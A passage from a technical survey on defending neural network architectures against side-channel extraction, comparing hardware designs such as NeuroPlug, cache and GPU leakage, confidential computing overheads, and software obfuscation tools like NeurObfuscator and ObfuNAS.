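NeuroPlug arranges a layer's three-dimensional block of tiles in a single sequence. It starts in one corner, takes the tiles at every depth there, then moves to the next position in the row, and continues row by row. The chip reads its input and writes its output in this order, so the output is already in order for the next layer.

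Because the chip reads and writes each map only once, an attacker can no longer work out the number of output maps by counting repeated reads. The exception is a layer whose inputs and weights are both too large to fit on the chip, because the chip then has to read the weights again for each part of the input. NeuroPlug stores several copies of the weights one after another, so that each read can use a new address, and keeps the number of copies secret.

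The chip also spends the same time on every bin, enough to process the maximum number of tiles the designer allows per bin. Unlike SparseLock, NeuroPlug can split a tile between two bins and leave part of a bin empty. The empty space provides the random noise.

An observer who measures the traffic sees

Y = CX + N

where X is the real number of tiles in a layer, C is the fraction of the data that remains after compression, and N is the noise. N includes a constant that is different for each model. That constant and the settings for the random part belong to the model's key and not to the hardware.

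Compression protects the structure even if the observer learns how much of the traffic is noise. If a layer's traffic is equivalent to 250 tiles and the observer learns that 50 are noise, 200 remain. Without compression, the layer would have 200 real tiles. But Shrivastava and Sarangi found that networks compress by factors of between 1.5 and 40, so the 200 could represent anything from 300 to 8,000 real tiles. Running the network again does not help the observer much, because repeated runs do not reveal the compression factor.

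The first layer is the most vulnerable because an observer who chooses the input can estimate how well it compresses. In later layers, the data depend on weights that the observer does not know. NeuroPlug therefore mixes dummy data into the first layer's tiles before compressing them.

Shrivastava and Sarangi multiply the number of guesses needed for each layer and get totals of about 10²⁶ for AlexNet, 10⁷⁰ for VGG16 and 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet18. The VGG16 total is equivalent to about 24,000 guesses for each of its 16 layers. The guesses multiply because the observer cannot check one layer at a time and has to train the whole network to test a guess. But multiplying also assumes that the layers are unrelated. Layer sizes in real networks usually follow a regular pattern, so one correct guess would make the next one easier.

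In tests of the networks that an observer might reconstruct, the best nine scored between 10 and 20 per cent on a set of images with ten classes, little better than guessing.

### How much information remains

To compare the designs, Shrivastava and Sarangi used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They included NeurObfuscator, a software defence that adds dummy calculations, and a source of random data that has nothing to do with the network. The SparseLock paper gives exactly the same figures for NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak, which suggests that both papers used the same test, so SparseLock's results are included here. Lower is better:

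| Design | Volume of traffic | Distance between write and read |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.859 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.635 |
| SparseLock | 0.749 | 0.331 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.456 |
| Random data | 0.234 | 0.324 |

Random data should reveal nothing, but a limited number of measurements always produces some apparent connection, so the useful baseline is the random data in the last row, not zero. For traffic volume, DNNCloak is 0.612 above random data and NeuroPlug 0.202, a reduction of two thirds. For distance, the reduction is a little over half.

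Shrivastava and Sarangi describe NeuroPlug's leakage as very similar to that of a random source. Their ordinary correlation figures for traffic fit that description, with NeuroPlug at 0.243, random data at 0.211 and DNNCloak at 0.923. Their mutual information figures fit it less well, since NeuroPlug's figure for traffic is nearly twice that of random data. SparseLock did better than NeuroPlug on distance and almost matched random data.

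A third measure, Fisher information, does not clearly separate the designs. DNNCloak, SparseLock and NeuroPlug all scored lower than random data on both signals. None of these statistics can be converted into a number of candidate structures, and none measures what an observer could learn by combining several signals.

### What NeuroPlug costs and leaves visible

DNNCloak ran 15.48 per cent slower than NeuroPlug in simulation. NeuroPlug, like SparseLock, gets its speed from compression, which on its own made the chip 2.52 times as fast as the unprotected baseline. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe the complete design as slightly slower than that baseline, so its other protections must cancel out the gain. A chip that already compresses its data might run at less than half its speed after adding those protections.

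SparseLock outperformed DNNCloak by much more than NeuroPlug did, on a simulated accelerator with the same specifications. NeuroPlug's extra protection, including the fixed time for each bin, therefore seems to reduce performance substantially, though the two sets of tests did not use exactly the same networks. The NeuroPlug paper does not compare NeuroPlug with SparseLock.

NeuroPlug adds about 1.58 mm² of circuitry when made with a 28-nanometre process. This would enlarge the 5.5 mm² accelerator that Shrivastava and Sarangi used for comparison by about 29 per cent, although they call the addition modest. Compression and encryption account for roughly half of it. Most of the added circuitry would matter less on a larger chip, if the same circuits could keep up with the faster memory.

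The design does not fully hide how layers connect, because an observer can still see the late read that reveals a skip connection. Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge this leak but expect the observer to struggle to tell which layer the connection comes from, because the layer boundaries are disguised. Since skip connections are common in modern networks, their number alone could help identify a familiar design.

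The tests covered three image classifiers and no language models. Shrivastava and Sarangi expect NeuroPlug to work for transformers, the type of network behind language models, but left out any results for lack of space. They argue that such models are too large to be easy targets and that attackers are more likely to target small networks. Without those results, it is unclear how well a language model's data would compress, and both NeuroPlug's speed and part of its protection depend on that.

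No one outside the team appears to have published a test of NeuroPlug. This matters because several earlier defences that Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke also had favourable results published by their designers.

Other recent hardware work focuses on different leaks. *PermuteV* (2025) presents a processor core for small devices that resists attacks based on electromagnetic emissions. It mentions an earlier chip that protects a network's structure and weights from such attacks by masking, which combines the values with random numbers during the calculation. That chip takes 3.5 per cent longer to run a network, but its area is 5.9 times as large.

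## What limits does the execution environment impose?

Most of the defences described so far need changes to a chip or to its memory controller, the circuit that sends requests to off-chip memory. Someone who rents a GPU or writes a phone app can't make those changes. Defences on the memory bus also have little effect against observers who watch a processor's cache or power supply. Cloud customers can switch on confidential computing, which encrypts their data but does not hide the pattern of accesses.

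Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) argue in *ObfuNAS* that earlier defences "require low-level modification and are limited by the execution environment". Their criticism covers Liu and colleagues' combination of shuffling, address randomisation and dummy accesses, as well as two software defences. *ObfuNAS* changes the network itself, so it needs no special access to the machine.

### What a defence needs from the machine

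The hardware defences have five requirements in common:

| Requirement | Purpose | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the memory controller or accelerator | Changing addresses and adding accesses before requests leave the chip | Chip designer |
| Private on-chip memory | Holding data during a shuffle, or an ORAM's stash and position map | Chip designer |
| A secret key | Computing permutations and re-encrypting data | Model owner, if the chip can store the key safely |
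| Spare memory bandwidth | Carrying shuffles and dummy accesses | Whoever chooses the chip and the workload |
| Tolerance for scattered accesses | Reading data that no longer sit next to each other | Depends on the memory and on the size of the pieces moved |

A company that designs its own accelerator can provide all five, but most owners run their networks on someone else's chips, usually Nvidia's. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92 per cent.

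Nvidia's GPUs are hard to modify or even to study. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to work out what the security processors inside an H100 GPU do. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but most of the security software exists only inside the GPU or as compiled programs. The researchers intercepted messages between the driver and the hardware and compared them with Nvidia's patents, but some details remained unclear. The GPU also checks Nvidia's digital signature on important firmware before running it, so a customer who wrote a version that shuffled memory could not simply load it.

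On a rented machine, the owner has to deliver the secret key to a chip in someone else's building. The usual method is attestation, in which the hardware signs a report that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. The owner releases the key only after checking the report.

Scattered accesses are slow because a memory chip has to copy a whole row of data into a buffer before it can read a value from that row. Further reads from the same row are quick, but a read from another row has to wait for a new copy. A network normally reads long runs of neighbouring data, and address randomisation breaks up those runs.

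The loss depends on the size of the pieces scattered. Jain and colleagues scattered a language model's weights in 2 MB pages and found no measurable slowdown during normal running. Each page still holds a long run of neighbouring weights. Liu and colleagues' design instead permutes individual addresses. If each address held a two-byte weight and the memory delivered 64 bytes at a time, a fetch might bring in only one useful weight instead of 32. Permuting whole 64-byte blocks would avoid that waste but would still scatter the rows. Liu and colleagues' overhead figures count only accesses, so they leave out both effects.

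### Where an observer can stand

A defence for the memory bus may do nothing against someone who measures the same network from elsewhere:

| Position | What the observer can measure | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bus | Addresses, reads and writes, timing | Oblivious RAM, shuffling with randomised addresses and dummies, later accelerator designs, address-encrypting memory |
| Operating system or hypervisor | Page faults, running time, bandwidth used by each tenant | Padding, so that different networks produce the same pattern |
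| Shared processor cache | Which parts of the cache the network's software uses, and when | Dividing the cache between programs, or using separate servers |
| GPU performance counters | Traffic volumes and the running time of each GPU program | Blocking access to the counters; dummy traffic blurs the volumes |
| PCIe link between processor and GPU | Contents, sizes and timing of transfers | Encryption for the contents, padding for the sizes and timing |
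| Another GPU on the same server | How much host memory a neighbour touches, and for how long | Placing tenants on separate memory controllers |
| Power supply | Repeating patterns of calculation | Masking and balanced circuits, which mainly protect weights |

Several of these gaps arise from where the defence sits in the hardware. A memory controller handles only the requests that the caches could not serve, so if it permutes addresses or adds dummy accesses, a program watching the cache still sees the network's original access pattern. Permuting addresses also doesn't hide the power a chip draws for its calculations, because the chip draws that power wherever the data are in memory.

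The operating system is hard to defend against because it normally manages the memory that the network uses. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the operating system from reading the contents of that memory, but the operating system may still see which pages cause faults. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, list page faults, timing, cache contention and memory bus behaviour among the ways a TEE can leak. To hide a network's structure from the operating system, software would have to pad different networks to the same size.

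### Shared caches

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) extracted the structures of neural networks running on an ordinary processor. Such networks rely heavily on matrix multiplication, and the number and size of the multiplications depend on the layers. Software libraries split the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's cache. Without observing the memory bus, another program on the same chip can time its own memory accesses to learn how the library is using the shared cache, which reveals the approximate matrix sizes.

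The number of candidate structures left after the attack depended on the matrix library. The figures given earlier, 16 for VGG-16 and 512 for ResNet-50, are for OpenBLAS. With Intel's MKL, which handles small matrices differently, the attack left 64 and 6,144. The number of possible structures before the attack is less certain. For VGG-16, Yan and colleagues give more than 4 × 10³⁵, while Mohammadi and colleagues report 5.4 × 10¹².

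A cloud provider can protect its customers by putting each one on a separate server, but this wastes capacity. It can stop programs from sharing pages of memory, but this defeats only one of the two measurement methods that Yan and colleagues used. It can also divide the cache between programs, using a feature that some Intel processors already have. This leaves the network with less cache, so its library has to use smaller blocks, but Yan and colleagues consider this a good trade-off.

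An application developer can change only the software. Yan and colleagues suggest dividing the matrices less aggressively, which would make the attacker's measurements less precise. Storing numbers in fewer bits also helps in layers with small matrices, but large layers remain exposed.

The 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues describes a more direct software defence, Telepathic Headache, which randomises the order of calculations inside each matrix multiplication. This greatly increases the number of structures that the Cache Telepathy attacker has to consider. It does not stop GANRED, an attack that relies on the network's overall effect on cache timing rather than on particular library functions. GANRED recovered the exact structures of AlexNet and three VGG networks. A defence designed around one attack's measurements can therefore fail against another attack on the same cache.

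### Power traces and neighbouring GPUs

Shuffling the order of calculations can also protect weights from someone who measures power consumption. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues tested this on a small microcontroller in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025). An attacker could recover a weight from a few hundred power traces of the unprotected network. When the multiplications were shuffled, even 50,000 traces were not enough to recover the full weight, and the network ran about 4 to 10 per cent slower.

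Shuffling left the network's structure visible in the power traces. The test network had four layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and the five neurons in the first hidden layer appeared as separate blocks with or without shuffling. Puškáč and colleagues expected this because they designed the method to protect weights. It changes the order of the multiplications within a neuron, but the neurons and layers still run one after another. Such a small network on a simple processor is easy to inspect visually, and a trace from a GPU running thousands of calculations at once would be far harder to read.

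Blocking access to performance counters also gives only limited protection. Hu and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling software to measure traffic on a GPU, and a provider can deny such tools to ordinary tenants. But even without them, a tenant can sometimes learn about a neighbour by timing its own work.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied servers where each tenant had a separate GPU but the GPUs shared the server's main memory. One tenant's reads slowed down when a neighbour used many different pages of that memory. When the neighbour transferred 4 GB per second, spreading the traffic over a large area of memory caused a median delay of 80 nanoseconds, while reusing a small area at the same rate caused little or no delay. The delay therefore reveals something about the pattern of the neighbour's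 memory use as well as the volume.

Song and colleagues used the delay to estimate the length of a language model's answers, not to recover the model's structure. The estimates were very accurate when the attack worked, but the attack failed on about a third of new runs. It also needed a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory, and a production serving system with short bursts of traffic did not leak measurably. Putting the two tenants on separate memory controllers reduced the delay to less than a nanosecond. The cloud provider controls that placement, so a tenant who wants this protection has to ask for it.

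### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing means running a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Nvidia's version works with a processor TEE, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and extends the protection to the GPU. It encrypts data and commands that cross the PCIe link, which stops an observer from reading them directly. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed the structure and weights of networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

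The number and size of the transfers stay visible, but much of a language model's traffic never crosses this link. The server loads the weights into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) once, and the GPU reads them from there for every request.

The H100 stores data unencrypted in HBM and uses access controls to prevent other software from reading them. Gu and colleagues note that physically probing HBM is outside the threat model. Dense wiring and protective layers surround the memory, so trying to reach it would probably destroy the chip.

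Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say that the B100 does, but they could not test one because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues say that HBM is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, but they cite work by Gu and colleagues, whose experiments used only the H100, a Hopper GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths includes only PCIe transfers, GPU commands and the links between GPUs. The question remains open because, according to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's public overviews leave many technical details undefined.

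Encrypting the contents of HBM would do a great deal to keep the weights secret but much less to hide the network's structure, because the addresses and timing of memory accesses would not change.

Confidential mode also removes some tools an observer might use. Asad and Grunseid report that it disables detailed profiling of GPU programs and restricts fine-grained timers to prevent leaks, but the GPU's global timer still worked in their tests. Song and colleagues' attack used the same timer, though they did not report testing the attack in confidential mode.

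### Why the reported overheads differ

Published figures for the overhead of GPU confidential computing range from about 1 to nearly 40 per cent. Forough and colleagues give 4 to 8 per cent, while Jain and colleagues give roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Both papers cite Chrapek and colleagues, so their figures partly share a source.

The lower range is the loss of throughput, the number of words or word fragments produced per second, when Chrapek and colleagues ran a small language model on one H100. The higher range is for latency, the time a user waits. Jain and colleagues also cite a second H100 study for the higher range. Chrapek and colleagues report delays of up to 20 per cent for TEEs on ordinary processors, so the top of that range may not describe GPUs.

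Other measurements add to the spread:

| Test | Measure | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, one H100 | Lost throughput | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Lost throughput | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Extra wait for the first output | 21.8% and 27.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, tuned software | Lost throughput | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, tuned software | Lost throughput | About 3% |
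| Asad and Grunseid, one B200, standard software | Lost throughput | About 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, training | Lost throughput | 10% to 13% |

The second and third rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, in which Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models. They report the throughput gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential result. The table divides by the unprotected result, which is how people usually understand a loss of speed.

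Much of the remaining slowdown comes from how software launches work on the GPU. A GPU waits for the main processor to launch each kernel, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to every launch. In their test program, which imitates a 36-layer language model and makes about 181 launches per output step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence of launches in advance and started it with one command, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

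Larger workloads also reduce the relative overhead, because the fixed delays are a smaller share of the total time. Chrapek and colleagues saw this on the H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Using several GPUs requires encrypting the traffic between them, which accounts for the overhead in training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but their explanation fits the other results well.

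Recording the launches in advance may also help hide the structure. Each layer takes about five launches, so an observer who could count the encrypted commands might estimate the number of layers. Jain and colleagues point out that production systems already use recorded sequences, which do not reveal the order of the layers as they run.

These overheads come from confidential computing, which protects the data and the weights but adds no shuffles or dummy accesses to disguise the structure. They are therefore not directly comparable with the 4 to 39 per cent of extra memory accesses in Liu and colleagues' defence.

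### Probes on the memory bus

Servers usually keep main memory on modules that plug into a circuit board, and someone with physical access can place a probe between a module and the board. Lee, Jung and colleagues did this in Membuster, their 2020 attack on an enclave in an Intel processor. They targeted ordinary programs, but if such a processor ran a neural network, it would send the network's memory addresses over the same wires.

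Three attacks published in 2025 went further and compromised the encrypted data. Battering RAM defeated the memory encryption of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 memory, using a device that cost about $50. WireTap recovered the key that an Intel SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to newer DDR5 memory and to Intel TDX. WireTap and TEE.fail both exploited repeated ciphertexts, the weakness that Yuan and colleagues used to copy networks.

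These attacks matter here, although none were designed to recover a network's structure, because most of the defences assume an attacker who can read the memory bus, and the equipment for doing so is now cheap.

A stolen attestation key is more serious because a dishonest operator could use it to make an unprotected machine pass the owner's check. The owner would then send the model and its keys to that machine, and the operator could read the structure without studying memory traffic. GPU confidential computing is also at risk because it depends on the processor's TEE. Because AMD treats physical attacks as out of scope, the owner has to rely on locks, guards and contracts at the data centre.

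### Memory that encrypts addresses

Two designs from 2017, ObfusMem and InvisiMem, would hide the addresses by adding encryption circuits to the memory. The processor and the memory share a key. For each request, the processor encrypts the address and the read or write command, and the memory decrypts them before carrying out the access. The encrypted output changes every time, so an attacker probing the bus sees two requests for the same address as unrelated.

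Like ORAM, ObfusMem hides read-after-write dependencies, repeated reads and the address ranges of filters. But the memory performs only one real access, where the Path ORAM in the earlier example transfers 168 blocks. In simulations of ordinary programs, ObfusMem increased running time by an average of 10.9 per cent, while ORAM slowed the programs roughly tenfold.

Encrypting addresses does not hide the number or timing of memory requests. InvisiMem therefore sends packets at a constant rate, with dummy packets when the processor has nothing to request. To hide the run's total length, the owner would still have to pad it, as with ORAM.

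Neither design works with standard memory modules, which read the location directly from the address wires and have no key or circuit for decrypting it. Both designs need memory with its own layer of logic and a processor that supports the same protocol. The owner has to trust the memory's manufacturer as well as the chip's, because the memory decrypts every address. A chip designer could build most of the shuffling defences alone, but would need a memory manufacturer's cooperation for either of these designs.

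## Can software hide the structure without new hardware?

A network's owner can disguise its structure without changing the chip, because many different structures compute exactly the same function. The memory trace then reveals the disguised structure instead of the original. DNNCloak's false layers work in a similar way but need a modified accelerator, whereas these disguises run on an ordinary GPU. Their reported slowdowns range from about 2 per cent to a doubling of the running time. It is less clear how well they protect the network, because researchers have trained a model to reverse one of them, and a thief may find that a disguised structure works as well as the original.

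### Widening a layer without changing its output

Suppose a small layer receives the values 3 and 1 and produces two outputs:

- 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7
- 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2

The next layer multiplies these by its own weights, 1 and 4, and adds the results to get 7 + 8 = 15.

The owner now gives the first layer two more outputs and sets all their incoming weights to zero. The layer writes 7, 2, 0 and 0. The next layer needs two extra weights, which can have any value, such as 5 and −3. Its result is 7 + 8 + 0 + 0, which is still 15, but the chip moves twice as much data:

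| Traffic | Original | Widened |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read by the first layer | 4 | 8 |
| Values written by the first layer | 2 | 4 |
| Values read by the next layer | 2 | 4 |
| Weights read by the next layer | 2 | 4 |

An observer who sees only encrypted traffic will correctly conclude that the first layer has four outputs. The disguise relies on the encryption, because anyone who could read the weights would notice the zeros. A chip that skips zeros might also leave them out of the traffic.

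*ObfuNAS* (Zhou and colleagues) widens layers with zeros in this way. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) copies existing outputs instead. In the example, the first layer would write 7, 2 and 2, and the next layer would split its weight of 4 into two weights of 2. The result is still 15, and a chip that skips zeros would not skip the copy.

Other changes also preserve the network's function. The owner can deepen a network by inserting a layer whose output equals its input, or add a side layer whose weights are all zero. Branching splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and joins their results. Padding a 1 × 1 filter with zeros makes it a 3 × 3 filter.

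### How NeurObfuscator chooses a disguise

NeurObfuscator combines eight software changes to hide a network's structure. Six alter the network itself, and two alter how a compiler turns it into GPU programs. Compilers normally merge small steps, such as an addition, into the preceding layer to save time. NeurObfuscator can prevent some of these merges, so the GPU runs more separate kernels. It can also change how the compiler divides a layer's work into tiles. In one example, it changed the split of a dimension from 4 × 8 × 4 to 1 × 8 × 16. Both versions do the same arithmetic, but their running time and cache use differ.

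Most of the changes are expensive for the layer concerned. Li and colleagues measured the extra time for single convolutional layers:

| Change | Extra running time for the layer |
|---|---|
| Preventing merges | 14% to 15% |
| Branching into two | 21% to 27% |
| Branching into four | 38% to 49% |
| Adding a layer after it | 39% to 89% |
| Adding a side layer | 70% to 130% |

The tool therefore applies them only to selected layers. The owner sets a time budget, and a genetic algorithm searches for a good combination. It starts with 16 random disguises and runs each one on the GPU. A disguise scores well if it causes many errors in classifiers trained to read the trace and its running time is close to the budget. The algorithm keeps the best half, combines and alters these to make new ones, and repeats this for about 20 rounds.

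Li and colleagues measured protection with the same kind of error rate as Hu and colleagues, which counts the corrections needed per layer of the original network. The rate can exceed 1 if the observer sees many extra layers. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the rate reached 2.44 with a budget of 2 per cent extra running time, or 44 corrections for its 18 layers.

They tested the disguise of layer sizes separately. With the disguise, a classifier estimated that a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels (the separate maps that make up a feature map) had 207 and 93. The disguise increased that layer's running time by 2 per cent. Neither test measured the added running time from disguising both the order and the sizes of all the layers.

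The same experiments show how much memory traffic helps an observer. On undisguised ImageNet networks, classifiers given only the running time of each GPU operation had error rates between 0.18 and 0.30. Adding the volumes of memory reads and writes reduced the error rates to between 0.03 and 0.04, and adding cache statistics reduced them to almost zero. A defence that completely hid the memory volumes but did not change the timing would therefore still let an observer identify most of the layers.

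### Reversing the disguise

The classifiers in those tests had learned from undisguised networks, so an attacker who had studied disguised ones might do better. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *NeuroUnlock*. They argued that NeurObfuscator's changes follow a predictable pattern, and trained a model to undo those changes using pairs of original and disguised networks. On 200 random networks, the model reduced the average error rate from 0.62 to 0.20. When they rebuilt an image classifier called VGG-11 from the recovered structure, its accuracy was only 1.4 per cent lower than the original's.

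The attacker needs a copy of the disguising tool, and can reasonably be assumed to have one because Li and colleagues published theirs. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the protection should depend on keeping the random choices secret, not the method.

ReDLock, the defence Ahmadi and colleagues proposed in reply, makes such choices. For each layer, it decides at random whether to branch it, whether to add a layer after it and whether to add a side layer. It produces 20 disguised versions of the network and keeps the one that causes the most errors. It ignores running time when choosing, so it is also much slower.

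*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, instead searches for changes that make all the layers resemble one another, so that a classifier has less to distinguish them by. The search minimises the variation between kernels in running time and memory traffic. For ResNet-20, it reduced the variation in running time by 32 per cent.

These are average results for standard image classifiers:

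| Defence | Error rate before the reversal attempt | Error rate after it | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | About 2 times |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 | Budgets of 1.2 and 1.6 times |

NeurObfuscator looks much worse here than in Li and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, with a lower error rate and a larger slowdown. The later averages come from a different GPU and four other networks, which classify much smaller images. The budget may also have been different, so the 2 per cent figure for ResNet-18 is not necessarily typical.

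DNN-Alias has the highest error rates, but they depend heavily on the attacker's classifier misreading unfamiliar traces. The disguised networks differed from the originals by an average of only 0.1, or about one correction for every ten layers, so an attacker who read the disguised structure correctly would be very close to the real one. DNN-Alias presents this small difference as an advantage because it keeps the overhead down, but it leaves little protection if attackers' classifiers improve.

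All these disguises resist repeated measurement better than random noise does. The owner creates the disguise once and the chip runs the same disguised network every time, so someone who records thousands of runs gets a clearer picture of the disguised network but learns nothing new about how it differs from the original.

### Choosing a disguise that trains badly

Zhou and colleagues object that a structure can look very different from the original and still be worth stealing. In their example, the original network classifies 77.2 per cent of test images correctly. A search for the disguise least like the original produced a structure that reached 93.02 per cent when trained from scratch, so a thief who copied it would have had a much more accurate network than the owner's.

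ObfuNAS therefore searches for the disguised structure that performs worst after training. It assumes that the attacker reads this structure perfectly and can train it as well as the owner could. The disguised network still gives the original answers because the owner calculates weights that preserve them. The attacker does not have those weights and must train the structure from scratch.

Besides widening and deepening the network, ObfuNAS replaces simple steps with layers that have trainable weights. For example, a pooling layer that averages a 3 × 3 area can become a convolution whose nine weights are all 1/9. The owner sets those weights directly, but a thief who has to train the network may not arrive at them. ObfuNAS also adds false shortcuts between layers, which the owner cancels by multiplying their values by zero. In the thief's version, these shortcuts interfere with training.

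An evolutionary search, similar to NeurObfuscator's, looks for the lowest accuracy within a limit on the number of calculations. These are some of the results without such a limit. The columns for the two tools give the accuracy a thief would get from training the disguised structure:

| Network | Original accuracy | ObfuNAS | Extra calculations | NeurObfuscator | Extra calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
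| AlphaNet A0 | 77.78% | 77.41% | 31% | 77.96% | 68% |
| AlphaNet A6 | 80.82% | 80.85% | 12% | 81.23% | 39% |
| NAS-Bench-101, first | 84.61% | 82.65% | None | 87.11% | 437% |
| NAS-Bench-101, second | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% | 91.73% | 326% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% | 92.87% | 3% |
| NAS-Bench-301, fourth | 94.69% | 93.68% | 20% | 95.65% | 6% |

The thief loses at most 2.6 percentage points, and almost nothing for the AlphaNet models. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaNet has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and make large networks easier to train. These connections are common in modern networks, so this is a serious limitation.

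The comparison with NeurObfuscator is somewhat unfair, because Zhou and colleagues left out its two compiler changes and set no limit on running time. In two of the rows, NeurObfuscator's disguise needs more than four times as many calculations as the original, and a much larger network often learns better. A search with a budget of 2 per cent could not have chosen a disguise that large. Zhou and colleagues' main point still holds, because Li and colleagues left testing the disguised structure's accuracy after retraining to future work.

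Counting calculations also leaves out the overhead of the false shortcuts. A convincing shortcut requires the chip to read an earlier feature map again, which adds memory traffic. On a machine limited by memory bandwidth, this would take extra time even though the number of calculations stays the same.

### Should the owner hide the structure or make it useless?

*AdvProtego*, by Yan, Chang and colleagues, describes a defence that leaves the network unchanged. A second program runs on the same GPU and adds small dummy reads and writes, chosen to mislead the classifier an attacker might use to extract the structure. The owner can choose the dummies to make the extracted structure as different as possible from the real one or, as a separate goal, to steer the classifier towards a structure that performs badly.

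In tests on ImageNet, the first option gave an error rate of 1.57. With the second, the extracted structure was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the original, a far larger loss than with ObfuNAS. The network ran only 0.09 per cent slower. When Yan and colleagues pursued both goals at once, the defence did worse at each.

These results depend on how the attacker analyses the trace. The dummy traffic was limited to 1 KB, which is too little to hide a layer that moves megabytes. It works instead by exploiting weaknesses in the attacker's classifier, which the owner has to guess at. When Yan and colleagues used a poor stand-in for that classifier, the attacker lost only 4.1 points of accuracy instead of 10.3. An attacker who analysed the traffic volumes in another way might not be misled.

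Yan and colleagues state that ObfuNAS lowers the accuracy of the owner's network by about 1 per cent. This conflicts with the equations in the ObfuNAS paper, which imply that the disguised network produces the same outputs as the original, apart from rounding.

What a disguise needs to do depends on what the owner fears. If the owner wants to keep a rival from learning how the model works, the disguise needs to hide the true structure, and its accuracy doesn't matter. If the owner fears that a rival will make a cheap copy, the disguise has to perform badly. But a thief can always use a published design instead, so making the stolen structure worse only helps if the original was better than anything published. The original's lead may be small, and losing one or two percentage points of accuracy could remove it. This is the best argument for ObfuNAS, because a network that scores 87 per cent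 instead of 89.6 is otherwise still quite useful.

An owner worried about adversarial inputs may gain little from either goal. In the NeuroUnlock tests, attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time when prepared with the true structure of VGG-11, 0.3 per cent with the structure disguised by NeurObfuscator, and 51.7 per cent with the recovered structure. But attacks prepared with ResNet-34, a public network, succeeded 88 per cent of the time, so an attacker could have tried a few well-known designs without extracting anything.

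### Ordinary compiler optimisation

A lower-overhead option is to rely on a compiler's normal optimisation. TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, can try many versions of the code for each operation and keep the fastest. Attacks such as DeepSniffer are trained to recognise the memory patterns of widely used software libraries, so custom code may make them less accurate.

Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia A100 GPU in *Compilation as a Defense* (2023). They scored the similarity between the extracted and real structures from 0 to 1. After 500 tuning trials, the score fell from 0.222 to 0.126 (43 per cent) for the object detector YOLOv4 and from 0.168 to 0.101 for the image classifier DenseNet121. The tuning took 83 GPU-hours across all the models and settings, but the optimised networks ran faster, which is rare for a defence.

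The attack was already performing poorly before the tuning, so these are small absolute changes. The test shows that optimisation can confuse an attack trained on other code, but it gives little evidence about attacks that expect optimised code. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built such an attack in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* and recovered layer sequences from networks that TVM had optimised.

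Li and colleagues had already warned that TVM's results are too predictable. They tuned one convolutional layer with 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same code each time. This is compatible with Trawicki and colleagues' later result, because they started from untuned code. Optimisation changes the trace, but an attacker who uses the same compiler can expect the same change. NeurObfuscator avoids this predictability by deliberately choosing a slightly slower version of the code.

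*NNReArch* (Luo, Duan and colleagues, 2022) also varies the compiled code, but to protect against electromagnetic measurements of a programmable chip. TVM normally uses the same settings for identical layers, so an attacker who has worked out one layer can quickly recognise the next. NNReArch gives these layers different settings. For VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, this raised the number of possibilities an attacker must check from about 63,000 to 170,000 and increased the running time by 3 per cent. A stronger mode, which makes some layers look like layers of other sizes, took about 15 per cent longer to run than normal TVM code.

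These totals are tiny compared with NeuroPlug's 10⁷⁰ for VGG16 because Luo and colleagues add the possibilities for each layer instead of multiplying them. They assume that an attacker can check each layer before moving on to the next. If that is true, the numbers reported for other defences would also be much smaller.

*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, addresses the different problem of protecting a compiled model file when an attacker already has it and can inspect or run it.

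### Software disguises and memory defences compared

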